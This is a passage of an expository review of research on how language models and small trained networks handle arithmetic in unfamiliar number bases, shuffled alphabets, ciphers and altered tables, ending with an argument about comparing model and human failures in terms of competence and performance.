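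Disabling the heads is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it may seem, because these heads carry information from the demonstrations, which were the model's only indication that the sums were in base 8. Without that information, a model would probably return to ordinary addition however it normally handled base 8. The model's errors are stronger evidence. When the units column added up to 8 or 9, Gemma left the last digit unchanged 84 times out of 100, so those answers ended in a digit that doesn't exist in base 8. In 16 of those 84 answers, it had still changed the first digit, as if it had written 58 for 13 + 35. That error would result from incompletely correcting a decimal sum, but not from adding column by column in base 8.

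Gemma had to infer the base from the demonstrations, whereas Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 the base. GPT-4 did far better than Gemma in base 8, so it may have used a different method, or the same one much more reliably.

### Do the features represent numbers or numerals?

In base 10, the models recall small facts, such as the last digit of 6 + 9, and combine them to answer new sums. Outside base 10, the decimal procedure with correction has the most support of the four ways of answering. Llama adds months in decimal and then converts the result. Gemma's errors in base 8 look like decimal sums that it corrected badly or not at all. There is little sign of a general column procedure, but none of these studies looked for a circle with period 8 while a model was adding in base 8. The models in these studies also answered without writing out their steps. A model that writes them out can add each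 column in decimal and do the rest in writing, as people do.

Decimal features might help explain why models add more accurately in base 8 than in base 9. When a column carries in base 8, you subtract eight from its decimal sum, so the remaining digit is odd or even as the sum was. In base 9 you subtract nine, which switches odd and even. A model with a circular feature that reliably separates odd from even numbers would have a small advantage in bases 8 and 16, but not in 9 and 11. GPT-4's scores fit this pattern, but nobody has tested the idea, and a simpler explanation is that more text uses bases 8 and 16.

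It is harder to say whether decimal features amount to a model of number. The calendar experiment suggests that they do, because the model treats "August" as 8 even though the word contains no digits. It also keeps 14 separate from 2, although both lead to February. On the other hand, many errors affect one digit regardless of the size of the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the main pattern in GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, where the numeral gains a digit but the quantity increases by only one. The mixed results of Kvinge and colleagues are consistent with this, since models sometimes reconstructed a mathematical structure such as the plane, but only a patch of it.

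A decimal layout doesn't by itself rule out a model of number. One theory of human arithmetic holds that people also convert every numeral into a code made of powers of ten. The important question is whether the model puts the right number into that code, as it did in the calendar task. In base 8, 25 means twenty-one and 16 means fourteen, so a model that had understood the numerals would represent their sum as thirty-five. Gemma usually answered sums like this as if the numerals were decimal, which here would give 41. The same kind of features can represent a quantity in one task and a misread numeral in another.

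## Does a network trained only on arithmetic learn numbers or numerals?

The decimal features in language models may only reflect the decimal text they were trained on. To rule this out, researchers train small networks on arithmetic alone. These networks start with random parameters, so they have had no more exposure to base 10 than to base 9 before training, and the researchers know every training example. Researchers can also train identical networks on the same function in different bases, changing only the notation.

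### A clock with 113 hours

The best-understood of these networks comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It has one layer and was trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves 37. Each number had its own token without digits, so the input contained almost no notation and nothing in it showed that 51 comes after 50.

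The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and was tested on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The general method it had found was rotation, much like the circular features in language models. The network places each number on several circles and adds the angles. On each circle it then gives every possible answer c a score proportional to

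cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is the right remainder. Here k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. This network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and adding the five scores makes the right answer stand out from its neighbours.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything except those five made them slightly better. They also replaced each of 433 of the 512 neurons with a simple formula based on a single frequency, and accuracy didn't change.

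The rotation method began to form after about 1,400 passes, but test accuracy jumped only thousands of passes later, when a training penalty on large parameters removed the network's memorised answers. Until then, the test score looked like pure memorisation even though the network was building a general method.

This result bears on Bender's argument that a network can't get meaning from form alone. The network received only arbitrary labels and correct answers, yet it arranged the labels in a way that matches how the numbers add. It learned the structure of this small number system, though it had no way to connect the labels to quantities of anything.

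Networks also use this method with other inputs and operations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar rotations in a network that receives the numbers as images instead of tokens. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks learn to multiply with remainders by turning multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Earlier researchers thought the multiplication method was messy because they looked for patterns in the numbers' usual order. However, training settings can change which mechanism a network learns, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

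With one token for each number, this experiment can't separate numbers from numerals. For that, the same number has to appear in different notations.

### Common divisors and last digits

In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained networks to find the largest number that divides two given numbers, such as 4 for 8 and 12. The numbers went up to a million, and each network received them as digits in one base. The table shows each network's accuracy on random pairs and how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it could give correctly.

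| Base | Accuracy (%) | Divisors correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 7 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 5 |
| 6 | 91.5 | 19 |
| 7 | 62.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 84.7 | 13 |
| 11 | 61.8 | 2 |
| 30 | 94.7 | 27 |
| 31 | 61.3 | 2 |
| 420 | 96.8 | 38 |

About 61% of random pairs of integers have no common divisor above 1, so a network that always answered 1 would score about 61%. The networks for bases 11 and 31 scored barely higher. A larger network didn't help in base 31.

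Charton could predict almost every answer, right or wrong. Each network learns a short list of divisors and outputs the largest one on it that divides both numbers. At first, the list contains only 1 and products of the primes that divide the base. When the right answer is 15, the base-10 network therefore outputs 5 and the base-2 network outputs 1.

These are the divisors that can be detected from a numeral's last digits. For example, a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its base-6 numeral ends in 0 or 3, because every column except the last stands for a multiple of 6, which is also a multiple of 3. In base 8 the last digit isn't enough, because 8 isn't a multiple of 3.

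| Number | Divisible by 3? | In base 6 | In base 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | No | 21 | 15 |
| 21 | Yes | 33 | 25 |
| 15 | Yes | 23 | 17 |
| 23 | No | 35 | 27 |

In base 8, thirteen is written 15 and twenty-one is written 25. Both end in 5, but only twenty-one is divisible by 3, so the last digit isn't enough to tell. One test that works is to alternately add and subtract all the digits, starting from the right, and check whether the result is divisible by 3. This gives 5 − 2 = 3 for 25 and 5 − 1 = 4 for 15.

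At this stage the networks had learned about numerals, since what they could do depended on how a number ends in one particular base. Some later learned divisors that can't be recognized from a number's ending, such as 3 in base 1000, where divisibility depends on every digit. One base-1000 network made no visible progress for about 100 rounds of training, then its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds.

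The training examples mattered too. Almost all the numbers in the first experiments were large, because most numbers below a million have six digits. When Charton included many more small numbers, every base in the study scored between 94% and 99%. Bases 10 and 11, which had been 23 points apart, scored 97.6% and 97.4%. The notation had made the function harder to learn in base 11, but not impossible.

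### The same mistakes in different bases

The Collatz sequence gives a harder test. If a number is even, you halve it. If it is odd, you multiply by 3, add 1 and halve the result. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained networks to do many of these steps at once. Starting from an odd number, the network has to apply the odd rule until the result is even, then keep halving until the result is odd again. For example, 7 leads to 11, 17, 26 and 13, so the answer is 13.

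They trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each, with numbers up to a trillion.

| Base | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 16, 24 and 32 | 99.7 |
| 8 | 99.5 |
| 10 | 95–99 |
| 9 | 83 |
| 7 | 70 |
| 5 | 55 |
| 11 | 37 |
| 3 | 25 |

The hard part is working out how many times to apply each rule. This depends on the last few digits of the number in base 2. For example, 7 is 111 in base 2, and the three 1s at the end mean that the odd rule applies three times. Base 8 shows these binary digits directly, since each base-8 digit stands for three of them. In an odd base, you need every digit just to tell whether a number is odd or even. For example, 14 is written as 15 in base 9, and it is even because 1 + 5 is even.

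Yet the networks failed on mostly the same numbers whatever the base. Charton and Narayanan gave the base-15 and base-17 networks the same 100,000 test numbers. Both were right on 80,997 and wrong on 16,955, so they disagreed on about 2%. The base-11 network was at least 96% accurate on numbers whose binary numerals end in 001 or 1011, and under 1% accurate on all others. All the networks learned groups of numbers defined by such binary endings in the same order, and a network's accuracy depended on how many groups it had learned.

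The networks sorted the numbers by a property that doesn't depend on notation, even though a number's digits in base 15 are usually very different from its digits in base 17. If each network had relied on familiar digit patterns in its own base, the networks should have failed on different numbers. This result, which comes partly from the networks' errors, is better evidence for a model of number than their accuracy scores are.

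In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by a power of two, because the network had stopped halving too soon. For 53, the right answer is 5, reached by halving 80 four times. A network that had learned to halve at most three times would answer 10.

Charton and Narayanan wondered whether the networks first convert their input to base 2, so they trained other networks only to convert numerals from one base to another. Only eight of 108 reached 98% accuracy, all between closely related bases, such as 4 and 2 or 12 and 24. It therefore seems unlikely that the original networks convert the whole numeral. But the Collatz task needs only the last few binary digits, and a network might find those without being able to do the full conversion.

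### How many examples does each base need?

A network that is still inaccurate in some base after hundreds of millions of examples might just be learning that base slowly. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) instead measured how many different training numbers a network needs to reach 90% accuracy on numbers it hasn't seen. The task was a single step of the Collatz sequence, in which n becomes n/2 if it is even and 3n + 1 if it is odd, for numbers up to 200,000. A second experiment replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1. The figures below are averages of two runs, and a dash marks a base that the experiment didn't include.

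| Base | Numbers needed, 3n + 1 | Accuracy with 2,000 numbers, 3n + 1 (%) | Numbers needed, 5n + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 410 | 99.9 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 1,700 | 95.6 | 7,900 |
| 24 | 2,000 | 89.9 | – |
| 16 | 5,500 | 44.7 | 7,600 |
| 8 | 6,200 | 49.2 | 10,800 |
| 2 | 7,300 | 49.0 | – |
| 10 | – | – | 470 |
| 20 | – | – | 2,000 |

On the original task, the base-8 network needed about 15 times as many training numbers as the base-6 network. A researcher who used 2,000 numbers could easily have concluded that the base-6 network had learned the rule and the base-8 network hadn't, but with 64,000 the networks for every base were at least 99.9% accurate.

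The difference comes from carrying. To multiply by 3, you multiply each digit by 3 and add the carry from the right, which is 0, 1 or 2. In base 6, the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, and all three contain two sixes, so you carry 2 whichever carry you received. In base 8, 15 contains one eight but 16 and 17 contain two, so the carry you pass on depends on the one you received. Changing the rightmost digit can then change every digit of the product.

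| n | 3n + 1 | n in base 6 | 3n + 1 in base 6 | n in base 8 | 3n + 1 in base 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 511 | 442 | 2211 | 252 | 777 |
| 173 | 520 | 445 | 2224 | 255 | 1010 |

(The Collatz rule would halve 170 because it is even, but 170 still serves to illustrate the multiplication.) Changing the last digit of n changes at most the last two digits of the result in base 6, but can change all of them in base 8. Carries stay local when the base is a multiple of 3, and in those bases the last digit also shows whether a number is divisible by 3.

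Gomezjurado Gonzalez made this prediction before training the networks. Base 6 needed far fewer examples than base 8 despite having longer numerals, which counts against the alternative explanation that bases with shorter numerals are easier. The 5n + 1 experiment is especially convincing because the easy bases changed to 10 and 20, the multiples of 5, and base 6 became one of the hardest. How easy a base is therefore depends on the function.

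Carrying doesn't explain why base 6 needed fewer examples than bases 12 and 24. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that bases with fewer digit symbols did better, perhaps because a small training set covers them more fully. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, give a similar explanation for their results on addition and multiplication. Networks they trained from scratch needed less data in base 10 than in base 100 or 1000, and each digit symbol appeared at least ten times as often in base 10. When they instead started from models already trained on text, the bases did about equally well on addition.

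### A network that takes the base as an input

All the networks above worked in a single notation. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained one network on bases 2 to 30 together. It received a decimal number below 1,000, a base and a column, and had to give the digit in that column when the number is written in that base. For 255 in base 16, the digit in the ones column is 15. The network was 99.83% accurate on combinations of number and base that weren't in its training data, though it had trained on each base with other numbers.

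A small network can therefore treat the base as a setting, at least for this task. How it does so is less clear. For a number N, a base B and a column D, counted from 0 on the right, the answer is the remainder when the whole-number part of N/B^D is divided by B. Probes recovered B^D and N/B^D almost perfectly from the network's activity at the token for the column. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with what they would have read for a different question. The answer changed as expected 99.84% of the time when the other question had a different column, but never when only the number or base was different. So the network didn't use the value of N/B^D from that token to produce the answer, though it may still calculate the same value elsewhere.

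Gomezjurado Gonzalez's results show why probes need an untrained network for comparison. In base 8, a probe on an untrained network could perfectly recover a number's remainder after division by 8, because that remainder is the number's last digit. Training made a difference only for features that combine several digits, such as the first digit of the answer.

### Does this explain the gap in addition?

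These experiments show that a gap between bases isn't by itself a sign of memorising. The base-8 network needed more examples than the base-6 network, although neither had seen any text and both learned a method that worked on new numbers. But the size of the effect depends on the function, so we have to ask how notation affects addition.

The difficulty of carrying probably differs very little between neighbouring bases. When you add two digits, an incoming carry changes the outgoing one only if the digits add up to one less than the base, as 4 + 4 does in base 9. One pair of digits in eight does this in base 8, one in nine in base 9 and one in ten in base 10. If carrying were all that mattered, base 9 would be about as easy as base 8, so greater familiarity with base 8 remains a better explanation for GPT-4's much higher score there.

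Small networks can also learn to add outside base 10. In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on three-digit sums in bases 3, 4 and 5, with a separate network for each base. With the ordinary rule for carrying, the networks were almost perfect on six-digit sums and stayed accurate on sums of up to ten digits. They did much worse with most of the more irregular carrying rules the researchers devised.

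Dawes and colleagues helped the networks a good deal by presenting the digits in columns from right to left, as in school. The digits were arbitrary symbols, with nothing to show that 2 is more than 1. The networks may therefore have learned only the column procedure and nothing about how large the numbers are.

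## Do models and people cope alike with other unfamiliar formats?

Models and people cope alike only in some cases. On simple letter puzzles, people do about as well with a shuffled alphabet as with the ordinary one, while the language models of 2022 to 2024 did much worse. On harder puzzles, an unfamiliar alphabet can lower people's scores too. The studies of ciphers, foreign number words and altered tables tested only models, so they don't show whether people would do better, but they help explain what goes wrong in the models and what helps.

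### Letters in a new order

If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter introduced puzzles like this in the 1980s as a simple way to study analogy. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored higher on most types of these puzzles than 57 university students did on average.

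Hodel and West objected in their *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data. They put a "fictional alphabet" beginning x, y, l, k, w, b in the prompt, and GPT-3's accuracy fell. Shuffling the alphabet is a little like changing the base, because the symbols are familiar but the habitual answer is wrong. But you can read the new order in the prompt, whereas people adding in base 8 usually have no addition table in front of them.

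In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave such puzzles to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols. They also made some puzzles harder by adding up to three differences between the example and the question. With one such difference, the example might be abcd and the question iijjkkll, which should become iijjkkmm. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

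| | No further difference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

(GPT-3's 33.3% leaves out the symbol puzzles, so it isn't directly comparable with the other scores in that column.)

On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to another, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply, most of all with symbols. But people also did much worse with symbols once a puzzle had one further difference. On the hardest puzzles, people and models did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet, and shuffling it had little effect on either. So people cope well with an unfamiliar alphabet when the rest of the puzzle is easy, perhaps because they have attention to spare for looking up the order.

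Lewis and Mitchell also checked comprehension, as Wu and colleagues had done for number bases. They asked the models which letter came before or after a given one, and the models were mostly right. Similarly, GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most sums wrong.

Even young children can do these puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Each attempted five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five in an invented list of keyboard symbols. The table gives the percentage correct.

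| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children did worse than three of the models in the Latin alphabet, but better than all four with symbols. Practice may have helped the children, since the same five patterns came up in the same order each time. The models had their earlier puzzles and answers in the prompt, so they could have benefited too. A more serious limitation is that the models could write at most ten tokens per answer, which left no room for intermediate steps.

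### Was counting the real obstacle?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that GPT-4 could reason by analogy but couldn't reliably count positions in a list. They used Hodel and West's alphabet, which includes the sequence k w b f z t and, later, q a h v g m. In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, and t comes two places after f, so the answer is k w b t.

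Webb and colleagues gave puzzles with steps of one letter to 99 people and puzzles with steps of two to another 97. GPT-4 on its own solved 21.7% of the puzzles, far fewer than people did. It did somewhat better when asked to write out its reasoning, but still clearly worse than people. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people. When the researchers told this version not to use code, it solved only 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code.

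The preprint, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), includes GPT-4's full solution to the puzzle above. Nobody told GPT-4 what code to write. It used a short program to look up the letters' positions, which were 12, 13, 14 and 15 before the change and 12, 13, 14 and 17 after it. From these positions, GPT-4 itself worked out the rule, which is to keep the first three letters and move the last one on by two. It then used code again to apply the rule to k w b f, so the code did more than count.

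Two other results support the counting explanation. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of letters that were at most two places apart in the new alphabet and asked how far apart they were. It was right only 10.8% of the time. In the preprint, the version with code got nine out of ten puzzles wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two. In those nine, it assumed the step was one instead of using code to measure it. On the tenth, it measured the step with code and got the puzzle right.

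This is consistent with the comprehension check, in which models could usually name the next letter. Naming the next letter only requires finding the given letter in the prompt and copying what follows, while measuring a distance requires comparing two positions.

Counting doesn't explain everything. Stevenson and colleagues asked their models to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the puzzles fell from 68% with Latin letters to 46% with symbols. Llama had trouble with symbols on both tasks, as we'd expect if counting were the obstacle. Counting was probably a large part of GPT-4's difficulty, but some models also seem to have had trouble using positions they could find.

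Webb and colleagues argue that GPT-4 did solve the altered puzzle, even though code turned it into a familiar one about numbers, because people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms. Someone who does a base-8 sum by converting the numerals to decimal, for example, has still solved it. GPT-4 is also unlikely to have memorised the answers, because it did almost equally well with a second alphabet that the researchers had newly made up.

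### When the symbols don't matter

Lewis and Mitchell also tested 301 people and two models on number grids. In a simple grid, the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, which should be 6. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly lowered accuracy, but moving the blank away from its usual place at the bottom right did. The table gives the percentage correct.

| | Ordinary grid | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
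|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

The symbol grids left out puzzles that depend on numerical order, such as the one above, so a solver only had to notice which symbols were the same, without learning a new order. This suggests that the models' trouble with symbol alphabets came from the new order, not from the symbols themselves.

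Moving the blank hardly matters to someone who can see the whole grid. But GPT-4's score fell by over 30 points, even though it correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked. A likely reason is that models are trained to continue text, and a blank at the end can be filled that way. A format can therefore be unfamiliar to a model but familiar to a person.

### Common and rare ciphers

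In a shift cipher, you replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. The method is the same for every shift, but some shifts are much more common in text. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers on internet forums, Julius Caesar is said to have used 3, and 1 is an obvious choice for explaining the method.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts of a shift cipher. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. With every other shift it got less than 3% right. A shift of 2 is no harder to decode than a shift of 3, just as base 9 is no harder in principle than base 8.

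GPT-4's mistakes in decoding were often fluent English. When each letter of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." had been shifted 12 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded the result as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The model seems to have written a likely English sentence instead of working through the letters. Even with the common shift of 13, it was right 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and only 13% of the time when the answer was a jumble of words.

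McCoy and colleagues didn't test people. They expect that people would also do better on familiar tasks, but by a smaller margin than models do, because someone who can decode one shift cipher can use the same method for the others. That seems right for a patient person with pencil and paper.

In the same paper, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, 39% in lowercase words, and 17% in words with alternating capitals, such as "tWo HuNdReD". Metcalfe found that people also calculate differently with number words, but capital letters probably wouldn't affect them this much.

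Writing out the steps made GPT-4 better at rare shifts, though far from perfect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked it to decode seven-letter words. Without written steps it got none right at most shifts, and with them it averaged 32%. When the same task used numbers instead of letters, GPT-4 was almost perfect, so it could do the necessary calculation, but not reliably with letters.

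Prabhakar and colleagues found signs of three influences in the results:

- **A procedure with slips.** Accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again near 25. This makes sense if each step can go wrong, because moving back 25 letters is the same as moving forward one.
- **Memory.** Accuracy jumped at 13, even though 13 is the longest distance in either direction.
- **A preference for likely text.** Accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was as a word.

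Any one of these alone would give a different pattern. GPT-4 was using a general method, but how well it worked depended on how familiar the shift was and how plausible the answer was.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, depended much less on familiarity. It decoded ordinary sentences about equally well whether the cipher shifted letters by 12 or 13 places, but it did worse with 12 when the sentences were less likely. Its overall accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely text to 92% for the most likely.

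o1 also used many more tokens of reasoning on the rare shift, even where it was about as accurate. It did the same with acronyms, scoring 100% when it had to join the first letters of a list of words and 99.9% when it had to join the second letters, but using far more tokens for the second letters. This is the closest parallel in these studies to a person adding in an unpractised base, who can get the right answer but takes longer. Accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

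### Number words in unfamiliar languages

Many languages build number words on a base other than ten. In Drehu, spoken on an island near New Caledonia, 31 is "caatr nge caako", which breaks down into 1 × 20 + 1 + 10. School students in linguistics competitions get a few such words with their values and have to work out the system.

Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, gave two reasoning models puzzles based on ten languages. They replaced the parts of each word with invented ones so that the models couldn't solve the puzzles by recalling the language. The models often failed, but OpenAI's o1-mini solved essentially all the puzzles when the researchers inserted + and × signs. Unfamiliar symbols or words for addition and multiplication didn't reliably help.

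This shows that the models had trouble inferring how the words combined, not doing the arithmetic. It is less clear that the familiar signs helped because they were familiar, since using them also reveals part of the solution. A solver who sees a plus sign knows to add, but has to work out which operation an invented symbol stands for.

Another experiment seems to show that a change of base alone causes no difficulty. The researchers wrote simple puzzles in 15 bases, from 4 to 19 except 10, each with two sets of symbols. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all 30, GPT-4 solved 28, and GPT-3.5 solved 14. GPT-4's score seems to conflict with its performance on base-9 sums, where it got only 23% right.

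The puzzles require much less than addition does. The study's basic template gives decimal values for AB, AC and DB and asks for the value of DC. In a base-8 puzzle, for example, AB could be 41, AC 46 and DB 25. Changing B to C adds 5, so DC is 25 + 5, or 30. You can solve a puzzle of this form in any base with ordinary decimal arithmetic, without working out the base. You also never have to carry in the new base or write an answer in it. These results therefore don't show that the models could calculate in other bases.

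Bhattacharya and colleagues compare the models with human solvers, but they tested no people. They acknowledge that their comparison is with the best human solvers and that the average person might do worse. We can't conclude from this study that people in general handle unfamiliar number words better than models do.

### Tables with altered facts

A familiar answer can also interfere when the prompt contains the new information and the model only has to use it. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) changed facts in a football database, such as countries' capitals and players' nationalities. They asked 214 matched questions about the true and altered tables. The correct answer was always the one in the table provided. The results below show the percentage correct for three of the ten models, first on the true tables and then on the altered ones.

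| | Look up one table | Link several tables | Also compare rows or dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98 / 100 | 95 / 89 | 95 / 89 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 / 100 | 95 / 85 | 77 / 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89 / 69 | 78 / 35 | 41 / 31 |

GPT-5.4-Mini had no trouble reading an altered fact, but the gap grew to 10 points when it had to link tables and to 19 when it also had to compare rows or dates. Wang and Liu found that many of the explanations given with changed answers relied on real-world facts instead of the table. Similarly, a small reasoning model worked out the right base-7 digits for 66 + 50 and then wrote the decimal answer, 116.

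The pattern varied between models. Llama's gap was largest on the questions that linked tables, and it shrank on the hardest ones, where Llama did badly even with true facts. GPT-5.4-Mini's 19-point gap amounts to only 14 questions out of 74. Wang and Liu did not check whether the wrong answers matched the original facts, so some may have been ordinary reasoning errors.

The study had no human participants, and the models had to answer without step-by-step instructions or code. A database query would give the correct answer from either table because it uses only the stored values. Wang and Liu plan to compare such queries with a model's direct answers.

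### What do time, steps and code change?

People's clearest advantage is on short puzzles where they can see the shuffled alphabet. They can check it as often as they need to, and Lewis and Mitchell expected people to take about 20 to 30 minutes over 14 puzzles. When people add in base 8 without a table, familiar decimal facts interfere, so their steady scores with shuffled alphabets don't show that they would do as well at arithmetic. Many of the undergraduates whom Herman and colleagues tested misread base-16 numerals.

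In the two main alphabet comparisons, the models had much less chance than people to work through a puzzle. Stevenson and colleagues limited them to ten tokens, and Lewis and Mitchell didn't ask for written reasoning. GPT-4 did better in Webb and colleagues' study when it could write out its steps, and o1's results with ciphers suggest that longer reasoning might further reduce the gap between models and people. None of these studies gave people and a reasoning model the same shuffled-alphabet puzzles, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain.

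More steps help only if the model can carry out each one reliably. GPT-4 could subtract numbers but often made mistakes when moving back through the alphabet, so writing out the letter shifts still left most of its answers wrong. Turning letters into numbers worked much better, whether the researchers set the task that way or GPT-4 wrote code to do it.

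## If a model fails where people also struggle, what follows?

An accountant who says 27 + 62 is 89 in base 9 still understands numbers, so it seems unfair to conclude that a language model doesn't because it gives the same answer. The analogy is partly sound, but it supports only one of the two conclusions people might draw from it.

### The argument in steps

In full, the argument goes like this:

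1. People who understand numbers are slow and often wrong when they add in a base they haven't practised.
2. Their mistakes come from a lack of practice, not from a failure to understand numbers.
3. Language models also make more mistakes outside base 10.
4. The models' mistakes have the same cause as people's.
5. Therefore the models understand numbers as people do.

A weaker conclusion is that a model's mistakes in base 9 don't prove that it fails to understand numbers. This conclusion needs only the first two premises, which give a counterexample to the rule that anyone who does badly in base 9 doesn't understand numbers. A critic who replies that the rule holds for models but not for people would have to explain why.

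The strong conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because lack of practice would also cause mistakes in a system that had only memorised strings of digits.

Probabilities make the difference clearer. By Bayes' rule, seeing the mistakes changes the odds that a model understands numbers as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(mistakes | understanding) / P(mistakes | no understanding).

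Suppose, for illustration, that we start with even odds that a model understands numbers, and that a model without understanding would make this many mistakes 95% of the time. If a model with understanding would do so only 2% of the time, the mistakes reduce the probability of understanding from 50% to about 2%. If it would do so 60% of the time, because understanding is often not enough to get base 9 right, the probability falls only to 39%. The fact that people also struggle in base 9 is a reason to choose a figure nearer 60% than 2%. But the mistakes would count in favour of understanding only if systems that understand numbers made them more often than systems that don't.

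Accepting the strong conclusion on this evidence would be what the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls anthropomorphism, which means reading human tendencies too easily into a model's output. The survey also warns against the opposite error, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial. This means dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human, or holding a model to a standard that people wouldn't meet either.

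### Are the premises about people true?

Most people who have tried to add in base 9 would agree that it is hard, but few experiments have measured how hard. Even Krajcsi and Szabó's base-4 experiment had no base-10 condition for comparison.

Lack of practice also explains only some of the mistakes people make. The computer science students who read the 2 in the base-16 numeral 2A as two tens had misunderstood place value.

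Human scores depend on the conditions too. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how well people solve a set of abstract visual puzzles, notes that its averages might have been different with different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample. These averages measure how paid internet workers typically perform at a given rate of pay, rather than what people are able to do. Critics of AI can easily forget this and compare a model's average score with an imagined person who never makes mistakes. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it threatens comparisons between neural networks and people.

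### Competence and performance

The idea that people can understand numbers and still get sums wrong relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone gives the example of native English speakers who say "I swimmed" or lose their way in a sentence with many nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their attention or memory fails them. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the competence.

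Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to succeed at a task under ideal conditions. This definition avoids the word "knowledge", which may be the wrong word for a language model. They point out that performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student may pass a test by cheating, or fail it because of anxiety despite knowing the material. Researchers readily consider that a language model might succeed without competence, but seldom that it might fail despite having it.

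Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people can add in base 9 but sometimes need enough time to do it, whereas the models' errors reveal "limitations in their abstract capacity". If so, people and models get similar sums wrong for different reasons. But Wu and colleagues didn't test any people, and the research they cite in support is about how people reason about causes, which isn't evidence about how people add in base 9.

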